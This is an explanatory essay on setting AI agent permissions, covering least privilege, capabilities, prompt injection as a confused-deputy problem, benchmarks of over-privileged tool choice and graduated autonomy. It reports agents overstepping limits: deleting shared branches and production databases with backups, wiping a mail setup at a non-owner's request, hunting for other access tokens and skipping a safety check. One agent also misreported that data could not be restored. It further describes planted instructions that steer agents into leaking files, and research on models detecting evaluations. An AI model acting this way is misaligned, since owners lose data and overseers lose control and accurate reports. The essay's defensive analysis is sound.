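# Matching an AI agent's permissions to its understanding of what its actions will do

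## Permissions, consequences and situational understanding

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, to carry out tasks for a person. Agents now edit software, answer mail, move money and administer servers. The same tools would let them delete a database or send a confidential file to a stranger, so whoever deploys an agent has to decide what it may do without asking. A permission is a rule that settles this for one kind of action on one kind of resource. For example, an agent may be allowed to read any file in a folder but required to ask before deleting one.

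A natural principle is to match an agent's permissions to its understanding of what its actions will do. A company lets an experienced engineer run commands that could take its website down, because the engineer knows what they do and when not to use them. It gives a newcomer a practice server instead. However, an agent's understanding is hard to test, and an agent that understands what its actions will do may still act badly.

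### From a tool call to an effect

A language model produces only text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, explains how that text leads to actions. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a description and an input format. To delete a file, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and the file's path. Other software, called the harness, deletes the file and returns the outcome to the model as text. The model then writes another request or a final answer. The harness also supplies the model's instructions and memory. The developer's own program usually runs the tools, but Anthropic runs a few of them, such as web search, on its own servers, sometimes several times before the developer's program receives any output.

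Software can refuse a model's request, or hold it until a person has reviewed it, before it takes effect. This separation between request and effect also limits what the model can know, because it receives only the description and results of a developer's tool, never its code. If a tool is described as archiving old records but its code erases them, the model will find out afterwards, if at all.

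The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, offers a partial remedy by letting providers label their tools as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside systems. The harness can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive and unsafe to repeat. But the labels are only hints, and a dishonest provider can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. For anyone who needs a guarantee, the standard's maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox, which is an enforced boundary on the files, networks and commands an agent can reach. They also point out that even honest labels can't settle whether searching a mailbox is dangerous, because that depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. If it can also read web pages written by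 strangers and send messages, a stranger can plant an instruction in a page to get the agent to send out the user's private correspondence.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between an agent's competence, affordance and authority. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. Affordance is what the harness lets it express, such as a file edit or a deployment. Authority is the set of effects that the surrounding system will permit. For example, an agent repairing an online shop might work out that deleting a table of orders would clear an error. It has a command line in which to type the instruction, but its database account is read-only, so the command fails. With an administrator's account, the same reasoning and the same command would delete the table.

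An agent's authority alone determines how much damage it can do, so security engineers start there. Their standard rule, least privilege, is that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Zhang and Zhang argue that greater competence does not by itself justify wider authority, because evidence that an agent uses its authority effectively does not show that it will resist an attacker. They add that the stakes can rise even when the agent has not changed. For example, when an agent moves from testing a change to publishing it, the model and tools stay the same, but its next action affects a shared system.

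Their model also distinguishes the effects an agent requests from the effects that follow. Write Req(*a*) for the set of effects that an outside monitor has verified as the request behind action *a*, and Eff(*S*, *a*) for the effects the action really has when the system is in state *S*. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed the limits its user set, provided (among other conditions) that

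Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*),

or in words, that whatever happens falls within what the monitor saw coming. The condition fails when, for instance, someone updates a tool so that it does more than its call suggests. An agent could then understand its own request perfectly and still be wrong about the result.

### Five questions about an action

Situational understanding is an agent's grasp of the circumstances and effects of what it is about to do. It comes down to five questions:

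1. Where is the agent acting: on a test system or a live one, on its user's property or someone else's?
2. What will the action do?
3. Can anyone undo it at acceptable cost?
4. Whom does it affect?
5. Has someone with the right to decide authorised it?

If the answer to the third question is no, the action is irreversible. The usual examples are sending an email and deleting data that has no backup.

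Research on human operators has a similar scheme. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) divides her definition into three levels: perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. An agent that is about to change the structure of a database might perceive the letters "prod" in the server's address, comprehend that this is the live database and not a copy, and project that customers will be unable to log in while the change runs. The agent needs perception and comprehension to work out where it is acting, and projection to work out what the action will do, whether anyone can undo it and whom it will affect. Authorisation fits these levels less well because it depends on who owns a thing and what people have agreed to, which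 the agent can't learn by forecasting. The National Academies come closest to covering it when they ask that AI systems keep an up-to-date model of goals, assigned responsibilities and their human teammates.

Endsley also sorted errors by level. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* uses a version of this scheme in which errors of perception include unavailable data and data the person failed to check. Errors of comprehension include a wrong mental model and too much reliance on default values. The difference between missing and unchecked data matters a good deal for agents. If the harness gave the agent no way to find out that a server was shared, a better model might well make the same mistake, but the agent is at fault if it could have checked with one command and didn't.

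AI safety researchers use the almost identical phrase "situational awareness" for something else. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from earlier work, in which a model is situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether it is being tested or deployed. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) distinguishes five levels of situational awareness, starting with self-recognition. At the fourth, a model reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future existence, modification or deployment. These are consequences for the model itself, whereas situational understanding concerns an action's consequences for files, money and people.

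The two notions overlap where an agent has to tell a test from the real world, but otherwise an agent can have one without the other. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked after an interaction, detected evaluations at a rate of 45.5%, against 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. This large gain in situational awareness gives little reason to expect that Opus 4.6 will more often notice that a folder belongs to a colleague.

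### "Clean up old branches"

Git, the system most programmers use to store their code, lets a team work on several versions at once, each on a named branch. Local branches sit on a programmer's own computer, and remote branches sit on a server the team shares. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete them.

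The agent was acting on the shared server, and could have known this because it had just listed what was there. The command would delete every branch whose name matched the pattern, but a matching branch might not be old, since its name does not show whether a colleague worked on it yesterday. Anyone who still has a copy of a deleted branch can restore it, but if nobody does, the work may be lost. Anthropic classes the action as irreversible. The deletion affects everyone who uses the repository, most of whom took no part in the conversation. The user asked for a clean-up, but may have authorised deleting only the local branches.

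An agent needs a rough idea of where it is acting, what will happen and who will bear the consequences before it can judge whether it has permission. "Clean up old branches" plausibly covers removing three finished branches from the user's laptop when the server still holds copies, but not a mass deletion of other people's work. The agent does not need certainty, because it can ask, and asking whether the user meant the laptop or the server takes a few seconds. Researchers use the term "abstention" for declining to act, or asking first, when acting would be wrong or unjustified.

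We cannot tell from the command what the agent understood. It may not have realized that other people used those branches. It may equally have known this and thought the user meant the ones on the server, or known it, had doubts and gone ahead. Each of these would have led to the same deletion, which is one reason tests of understanding are difficult to build.

### The agent that reset its own email

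An agent can be highly skilled and still lack this kind of understanding. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and unrestricted command lines, and had twenty AI researchers try to break the agents over two weeks. The agents occasionally did impressive work unaided. In one instance, they spent several hours setting up an email service, researching providers and correcting false assumptions. Such work could also be lost quickly, as happened with an agent named Ash.

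The agent Ash belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another participant, Natalie, who had no authority over Ash, asked it to keep a secret, a made-up password. Ash agreed but later revealed that a secret existed, and Natalie told it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After some half-hearted suggestions and more pressure from Natalie, it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. It asked Natalie twice for confirmation, then wiped its local mail setup and reported success. Chris had to reinstall the setup by hand. The email was still in the mailbox at Proton, the mail provider, which a local reset could not affect.

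Ash got nearly all of the five questions wrong. It was wrong about where the email was, and therefore about what a reset would do to it. It did treat the step as drastic and twice sought authorisation, but from a person who could not give it. As for whom the action would affect, Shapira and colleagues conclude that Ash failed to realise that its owner would also lose the use of the mail. They liken this to the frame problem, the classical difficulty in AI of working out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Ash could have suggested a much less drastic remedy, which was for Natalie to change the password.

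Ash's competence was only part of the problem. The harness gave Ash no way to delete a single email, but Ash could destroy the entire setup from the command line. A tool for deleting single messages would have let Ash do what Natalie asked with almost no harm to Chris, though whether Ash should have obeyed her at all is a separate question. Restricting what Ash could do from the command line would have prevented the wipe, whatever Ash understood.

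This is one conversation, under deliberate pressure, from a study designed to find failures rather than measure how often they occur, so it shows only that such a failure can happen. Shapira and colleagues also caution that words like "believed" are shorthand for what an agent does and reports. With that caveat, they judge that their agents could carry out sub-tasks independently but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner.

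### Four reasons for dangerous actions

Ash and the branch-deleting agent were both trying to be helpful, but agents can cause harm for other reasons too. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: honest mistakes, overeagerness, prompt injection and misalignment. The agent's understanding matters more in some of these cases than in others.

An honest mistake is a failure of understanding. The agent misjudges the blast radius of an action, meaning the resources and people that one error can affect before someone has to give a new authorisation. For example, it takes a shared resource for a test copy, or another person's branch for its own. Better information or a better model would help.

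Overeagerness, in which an agent tries to help its user by doing something the user did not authorise, is harder to classify. One agent in Anthropic's examples met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another found that a safety check had blocked a software release, and tried again with an option that skips the check. These agents may have known exactly what their commands would do. Either they mistook approval of the goal for approval of the means, or they gave authorisation no weight, and only the first is a failure of understanding. Overeagerness is also hard to separate from honest mistakes. Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to overeagerness but also describes its cause as a misinterpreted instruction.

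In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a file, a web page or a tool's output to redirect the agent from its user's task to their own. The agent may correctly predict that a command will send a file to an outside address, but misjudge whose instruction it is following and so whether the action is authorised. Because the attacker engineers this error, good judgement on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that the agent will resist an attack.

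In the standard case, a misaligned agent pursues a goal of its own. Better understanding does not protect against this, because an agent that foresees consequences more accurately will pursue a bad goal more effectively. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not currently see this in practice. In September 2026, however, it described models that had broken into real companies' systems during security tests as "misaligned", even though they were pursuing their assigned task. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but did not check whether it was authorised to attack.

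Matching an agent's permissions to its understanding would therefore address honest mistakes and some overeager actions. It would do little against instructions planted by an attacker, and nothing against an agent that knowingly misbehaves.

### What should set an agent's permissions?

Developers and researchers have taken four main approaches. The first is to set limits in advance, using sandboxes and accounts with narrow permissions, that apply regardless of what the agent understands. The second is graduated autonomy, in which an agent gains or loses permissions according to its record. Some versions also set a ceiling that the agent cannot raise by performing well. The third is human approval, in which a person must agree to a consequential action before it runs. The fourth uses a reviewer model, a second model that approves or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect.

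## Fixed limits that do not depend on what the agent understands

The oldest of these approaches sets an agent's permissions by its task alone. An agent that has to read one folder is allowed to read that folder, however capable its model is, and software outside the model blocks everything else. The idea comes from the designers of shared computers in the 1960s and 1970s, who had to let many people run programs on one machine without trusting any of the programs.

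### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) proposed eight principles for protecting stored information. The best known is least privilege, under which every program and user holds only the permissions it needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Both reasons apply however good the program is. An excellent payroll program doesn't need permission to erase personnel files, so withholding it removes one way for things to go wrong without interfering with payroll.

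Two more of the principles provide a way to enforce least privilege. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses every request that no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this to a list of prohibitions because mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, the program stops working and a user complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed because the program keeps running. Lists of forbidden commands for agents have the same weakness, since a model that can't use the usual delete command can often write a short script that does the same thing.

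Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, and designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply this to agents in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, arguing that software should decide what an agent may do at each tool call rather than give it a broad credential once at the start. By the fiftieth call, the agent may have read a stranger's email or moved on to a different part of the job, so the original permissions may no longer be appropriate.

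### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

A computer has two ways to record who may do what. An access control list is attached to an object, such as a file, and lists the people and programs that may use it. A capability is an unforgeable token, held by a program, that identifies an object and gives the program the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to a ticket.

Capabilities date from the 1960s, when designers of shared computers gave each computation a list of them. Each capability pointed to a stretch of memory or a device and determined whether the computation could read it, change it or run it as a program. A computation could start another one with a shorter list. For example, a programmer's tools could let a faulty program run a piece of code but not read or alter it. Passing on a weaker right than one holds is called attenuation.

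In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy uses an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, to explain what can go wrong without capabilities. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler the right to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

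The compiler had authority from two sources, its customer and its own licence to write in the directory, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy calls it a confused deputy. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and some customers might have had good reason to write elsewhere in the directory. The engineers let the compiler choose between its two sources of authority, but some applications soon needed more than two. In Hardy's solution, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler holds a separate capability for its statistics. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give, and so can't make the compiler write there.

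Security engineers call rights like the compiler's licence "ambient authority". A program can use these rights just because of the account it runs under, without specifying which right it is using. Agents often have a lot of ambient authority. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe current agents as all-or-nothing, so a user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar has to let it read, change and delete every event.

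An agent that reads a stranger's web page while logged in as its user is in much the same position as the compiler. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses its user's authority to act on untrusted text. The agent's case is worse in one respect. The compiler's programmers knew which file was for statistics and which was for output, and lacked only a way to express it. A language model receives its user's request and the stranger's text in the same stream, and may lose track of whose wishes it is carrying out. Capabilities limit what a confused agent can reach, though they do not prevent the confusion.

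### Summarising a folder and emailing one person

Suppose Maria asks an agent to summarise the folder "Q3 reports" and email the summary to her colleague Dana. An outsider has put a document in the folder, and the document contains an instruction to find the payroll file and send it to an outside address.

If the agent runs under Maria's account, access lists determine what it can do. Maria is allowed to read the payroll file and write to anyone, so the computer lets the agent read that file and write to an outside address, although neither step has anything to do with her request. In a capability system, the harness gives the agent one token for reading the Q3 folder and another for sending a single message to Dana. Even if the agent is completely fooled by the planted instruction, it can't read the payroll file or write to the outside address because it has no token for either.

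The agent might give each document to a sub-agent to summarise. With attenuation, each sub-agent gets a token that lets it read one document but not send anything, so the sub-agent that reads the planted document can do little harm beyond returning a bad summary.

After the message is sent, the harness revokes both tokens. Revoking them earlier is harder. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that withdrawing access mid-job can seriously disrupt the user, but letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive. Agents add a further difficulty, because a model that has read a file keeps the text in its context after losing access to the file.

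These limits do not ensure that the summary is true. The planted document might still lead the agent to tell Dana that sales have doubled, and if the folder holds something Dana should not see, the agent may send it to her. Sharma and Grossman state that access control can keep an agent within its permissions but cannot ensure that it does the right thing within them.

### Five places to set a limit

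Developers can apply least privilege to an agent at five points. The table shows what each would mean for Maria's task.

| Point of control | Limit on Maria's agent | What the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | Reading and sending, but no deleting or forwarding | Calls to tools the task never needs |
| Whether this step needs the call | No sending until the summary is finished | A message sent while the agent is still reading strangers' text |
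| Arguments of the call | Reading only in the Q3 folder, sending only to Dana | The right tool used on the wrong file or person |
| Data returned | The reports without their salary columns | Leaks of data the agent had no use for |
| What a sub-agent inherits | Read access to one document | A helper with all of its parent's authority |

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, work on the first two. They point out that an agent asked only to summarise an email has no need of tools for sending, forwarding or deleting. If it can see those tools while it reads an attacker's message, the only remaining protection is the model's willingness to refuse. Their software therefore decides at every step which tools to show. Write *s* for the set of facts established so far, *R* for the facts a tool needs before it can run, and *α* for the facts that would authorise its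 use. The agent sees a risky tool only if the tool lies on the cheapest route to the goal and

*R* ⊆ *s* and *α* ⊆ *s*.

For the email tool, *α* might contain "recipient confirmed". Only a trusted step, such as a click by the user, can establish such a fact, so nothing in the body of an email can.

The software chooses the route with the lowest score. Each step adds 1 to the score, plus a risk penalty multiplied by a weight λ, which Iyer and Babu normally set to 2. The penalty is 0 for reading, 1 for changes the user can easily undo and 4 for irreversible actions. A single irreversible step therefore scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software chooses a route of six read-only steps instead, which scores 6.

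Iyer and Babu tested this on their own benchmark with seven commercially hosted models. It eliminated the high-risk calls that attackers tried to induce, and agents could still finish the tasks that needed a risky tool. The defence collapsed when Iyer and Babu let an attacker's text forge an authorisation fact. It also doesn't stop an agent from calling a permitted tool with the wrong arguments, such as sending an email to the wrong address, so developers need limits at the third point as well.

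The usual rule for sub-agents is that authority can only shrink as one agent delegates to another. In its security guidance for agents, Microsoft adds that every service an agent calls should check the caller's role and scope itself, because otherwise one service that trusts the rest becomes the weakest point in the system. Microsoft also recommends giving each agent a permanent role with few rights, and granting wider rights that expire when a specific task ends.

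### How AC4A, Progent and CaMeL enforce limits

AC4A, the system that Sharma and Grossman built, controls arguments and returned data. A permission in AC4A is a pair: a set of resources and an action. The resources form a hierarchy, so that

Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)

stands for the calendar events of one day, and a user can grant an agent "read" on that day alone. When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it, and the calendar application works out which permissions it needs. AC4A then subtracts the granted permissions from the needed ones and lets the call through only if nothing remains. If the agent holds read permission for 14 and 15 October and asks for events from the 14th to the 16th, the 16th remains and AC4A blocks the call. It repeats the sum for each action, so a right to read never helps to satisfy a need to write.

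Sharma and Grossman describe an agent that is asked to find room in a calendar for a meeting and makes room by deleting existing events. An agent permitted only to read and create events could not do this. AC4A applies the same permissions to web pages, so an agent using a browser sees only the parts of the page it may read. These protections assume that the application describes its calls correctly and that the user granted the right permissions. Information can also leak through what the agent may see. If the agent may read only one week of a calendar, an event marked "weekly" still suggests that the same event will occur the next week.

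Progent sets policies for individual tool calls and handles needs that change during a task. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), it can narrow an agent's policy automatically but needs someone's approval to widen it. Widening requires approval because a new permission can expose something new, while losing a permission may stop the work.

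CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agent first writes a program to carry out the user's request, and standard security analysis can then trace where the program sends its data. For Maria, the program would read each file, summarise it, combine the summaries and send the result to Dana. A separate model with no tools reads the documents, so a planted instruction can corrupt a summary but cannot add a step to the program.

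CaMeL's designers reported that their agent completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of everyday office tasks with planted attacks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. The approach also needs tools whose meaning is clear from the call. An analyst can check "Send this text to Dana", but many browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and a policy about the position of a click would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a workaround, which is to enforce the policy on the messages that the browser sends to the website.

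### The argument for limits from outside

The case for fixed limits does not assume that agents are bad at their jobs. It goes like this:

1. If an agent has the authority to cause some harm, one bad decision is enough for it to cause that harm.
2. However well an agent performs, it may still make a bad decision, through its own error or because of text that an attacker planted.
3. A limit outside the agent holds whatever the agent decides.
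4. Authority that a task does not need adds to the possible harm and contributes nothing to the task.

An agent should have only the authority its task needs, and software outside the agent should enforce this limit, regardless of how well the agent understands its actions.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second is strongest where there is an attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests. That would be an excellent record for most purposes, but an attacker can look for the other 1%. If attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of a hundred would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A real attacker does better than chance by using search methods to find inputs that look harmless but cause a model to break its rules. Engineers can prove that some conventional software will always enforce a policy,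 but no one can prove this for a language model.

The third premise calls for some caution because the limits are software too, and software has flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that in exercises on many large systems, users had always managed to write programs that got at information they had no right to. An outside limit has the advantage that the part doing the checking can be small. An engineer can read a few hundred lines that compare a call with a list of permissions, and those lines behave the same way every time. They also keep working when someone replaces the model behind the agent. Zhang and Zhang's proof makes this property precise, and it matters for judging how much a good record proves.

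I think opponents should attack the fourth premise, because it assumes someone can say what the task needs.

### Agents that choose the stronger tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents limit themselves by choosing the least privileged tool that does the job. It uses ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios in fields such as business, healthcare and software. Each scenario offers the agent six tools, three with low privileges and three with high ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the ordinary personnel system, which notifies people and keeps a log, write directly to the database, or use master credentials to overwrite every company directory.

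Yang and colleagues gave eleven models up to five turns each and made some low-privilege calls fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool while it still had an untried low-privilege one. Six models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying a single low-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35 scenarios.

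After one small Qwen model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its harm score on a separate safety test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege itself worked better, and brought Qwen3-8B's rate of such choices down to 27%.

The agents may not have realised how powerful the tools were. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) examined this by running all 544 scenarios on eight models. In some runs, each tool had a label giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. Other runs included an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry a failed tool before moving to a stronger one. A further set had both the labels and the instruction.

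They also found a gap in the benchmark's scoring. An agent that tries all three low-privilege tools once, gets a temporary error from each and then uses a high-privilege tool does not count as over-privileged, although every low-privilege tool would have worked on a second try. Kimi K2.5 appears moderately careful on the original measure, at 18.0%, but it used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. The table gives this second figure for the five larger models, followed in brackets by the percentage of scenarios completed without any high-privilege tool.

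| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 (5.5) | 76.5 (14.2) | 69.1 (19.9) | 57.0 (30.7) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 (18.8) | 73.0 (21.5) | 53.5 (39.5) | 39.3 (51.1) |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 (3.9) | 71.3 (5.7) | 67.3 (18.8) | 51.3 (30.7) |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 (50.9) | 9.7 (52.4) | 4.8 (68.9) | 2.4 (65.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 (11.9) | 5.9 (14.7) | 2.0 (30.0) | 3.3 (20.0) |

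Labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points on the benchmark's own measure, while irrelevant labels about response times did not help. But on most models, the agent mainly delayed using the stronger tool until it had tried the others, then used it even though the labels identified it as more powerful. The instruction changed the outcome more, probably because it specified what the agent should do after an error. Unlike most models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each low-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, which was safe but left the work undone.

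These results support the second premise, but the scenarios are simulations, the models are no longer the strongest available, and an agent that picks an unnecessarily powerful tool has not yet harmed anyone. The best models also did far better than the worst, so good judgement clearly helps. Still, even GPT-5.2 with both kinds of help used a high-privilege tool in 2.4% of scenarios. A harness that withheld those tools would have reduced this to zero without preventing any task from being completed, because the other tools were sufficient.

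### Deleted production databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his production database, the live one that customers depend on. It did so during a code freeze, a period in which he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and production databases, which would put live data out of the agent's reach even if it ignored an instruction like Lemkin's.

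In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, reported a similar loss. A coding agent running in the editor Cursor deleted the company's production database and its backups with one call to the hosting provider, Railway. By Crane's account, the agent had found an access token that someone had created to manage web domains but that also allowed deleting stored data. This was a failure of attenuation, because a token limited to domains could not have deleted the data, whatever the agent believed about its command.

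Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses a database incident in which a single failure could affect both the main data and the recovery data. Jarmak advises keeping the means of recovery where such a failure cannot affect it, and remembering that a warning in an agent's instructions does not limit what the agent can do. Backups that the agent cannot reach also change the answer to one of the five questions about an action, whether it can be reversed, because the owner can restore what the agent deletes.

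Reports like these show why a deployer might not want to rely on an agent's understanding. Lemkin's agent had a clear instruction and misjudged whether its action was reversible. We can't estimate from such reports how often agents delete databases, because people don't write reports when nothing is deleted.

### Objections and replies

**Open-ended tasks have no single smallest set of permissions.** A developer can list the permissions a phone app needs because the app does a fixed set of things, but a general-purpose agent does whatever its user asks next. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The agent needs access to that page and its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the smallest set of permissions changes. The harness could wipe the agent's memory,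 but then the agent loses what it has learned. If the harness keeps the memory, it has to set new permissions for an agent that may already have read an attacker's text.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's proposal is a reply to this. An agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can borrow more, for a limited time, within an envelope that its owner has set in advance. A ceiling rules out dangerous combinations. One such combination is reading untrusted text, reading private data and having a way to send information out or change things. If a session has already involved a fraction φ of the forbidden combination, the price of further authority goes up by a factor of

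1 / (1 − φ).

With one of the three properties the factor is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the agent cannot acquire the third. The session keeps these properties even after the agent gives up the permission, because the agent may remember what it read. Parkinson and colleagues present this as a design and leave open how well it would work. It would keep the limits outside the agent's control while letting them change with the task. But the owner of a truly general-purpose assistant would have to set a very wide envelope, and a wider envelope gives less protection.

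**Someone has to write the policy**, and people are bad at it. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, had more privileges than they needed. In Microsoft's description of how this happens with agents, a team gives an agent a broad right to read, then wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than the job requires. I suspect the cause is an asymmetry that Saltzer and Schroeder noticed. When a permission is missing, someone complains within the hour and the policy is widened, but nobody complains about excessive permissions, so policies become broader over time.

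A model could write the policy instead, but that brings back the problem of trusting a model. The risk is smaller if the model writes the policy from the user's request before reading anyone else's text. It may still misread the request, but no attacker can influence it. Christodorescu and colleagues also want policy languages simple enough that software can work out what a new rule adds to the agent's total authority. Until such tools are in common use, fixed limits will be looser than the argument for them requires.

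**Least privilege can withhold information an agent needs to understand its situation.** Suppose an agent has to close unused customer accounts. Least privilege might keep it out of the billing system, but then it cannot see that a customer with no recent logins is still paying. Without that data, it could close the account by mistake.

A partial solution is to grant read and write access separately. An agent that can read the billing records but not change them cannot damage them, though it could still leak them. A more careful solution goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder, who described programs that control access to a file and return only certain facts about it, such as the average of its values. The agent could similarly have a tool that returns only whether an account is still paying. This works when the developer can foresee what the agent will need to know, but unusual cases, where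 the agent most needs broader context, are the hardest to foresee.

**Harmless permissions can combine to cause harm.** Suppose one agent reads customer records and writes notes in a shared file, and a second agent reads that file and posts updates on a public website. Each has only the permissions its task requires, but together they can publish customer records. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) concludes that least privilege for each agent is not enough. Its method draws an arrow from one agent to another if their permissions span a sufficiently wide and sensitive part of the organisation, and either the first can write something the second reads or the two can communicate. It then counts the powers of every agent that the first can reach as part of the first agent's autonomy. The arrows help find risky arrangements, but they don't prove that anything has passed between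 the agents. If this objection is right, the whole group of agents needs more control from outside.

**The task may need a dangerous permission.** A maintainer's agent that tidies a shared code server must be able to delete branches. Software can restrict the agent to one project and keep copies of what it deletes, but a permission rule cannot easily express which branches a colleague still wants. Whoever deploys the agent has to rely on its judgement or someone else's for each deletion.

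## Permissions that widen as the agent proves itself

A fixed limit applies equally to an agent's first task and its thousandth. Suppose the agent that tidies a team's code server has proposed deleting 2,000 branches, and the maintainer has checked and approved every proposal. Under a fixed limit, the maintainer still has to check the next one. Under graduated autonomy, an agent with this record could be allowed to delete branches without asking, but it would lose that permission if its work got worse.

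Widening an agent's permissions in stages is an alternative to two common extremes. According to *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a post by engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, most teams give an agent either full access, which is risky, or read-only access, which leaves most of its value unused. Waiting for a person can also do damage. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network, where a failure can spread within seconds but a human investigation takes minutes to hours. The provider introduced the agents in stages, and they now resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults in minutes without a person.

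Fixed permissions are also coarse. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. They also prove that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. A sandbox can still block a forbidden action without predicting it, but if it lets the agent read email, it allows both the summaries and the extraction of reset links.

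Organisations face the same problem with people and usually solve it by watching them work. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) compares an agent to a new employee, who starts with supervised, limited or reversible work and gets broader responsibility after showing sound judgement for some time.

### How medicine entrusts work to trainees

Medical training has a detailed version of this practice. The Dutch educationalist Olle ten Cate developed the idea of an entrustable professional activity, a unit of clinical work that supervisors can hand over once they trust a trainee to do it. *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* distinguishes these activities from competencies, which are qualities of the learner. For example, admitting a patient to a ward is an activity that requires several competencies, including communicating well.

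For each activity, a trainee moves through five levels of supervision, which *Simulation training for emergency skills* summarises roughly as follows:

1. The trainee watches but does not take part.
2. The trainee does the work while a supervisor actively oversees it.
3. The trainee does the work, and a supervisor comes quickly if called.
4. The supervisor is at a distance or checks the work afterwards.
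5. The trainee supervises others.

The same person can be at different levels for different activities, which a single grade would not show. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* reports that supervisors trusted 98% of paediatric residents at graduation to care for newborns unsupervised and 77% to resuscitate and stabilise a patient, but only 53% to handle behavioural and mental health.

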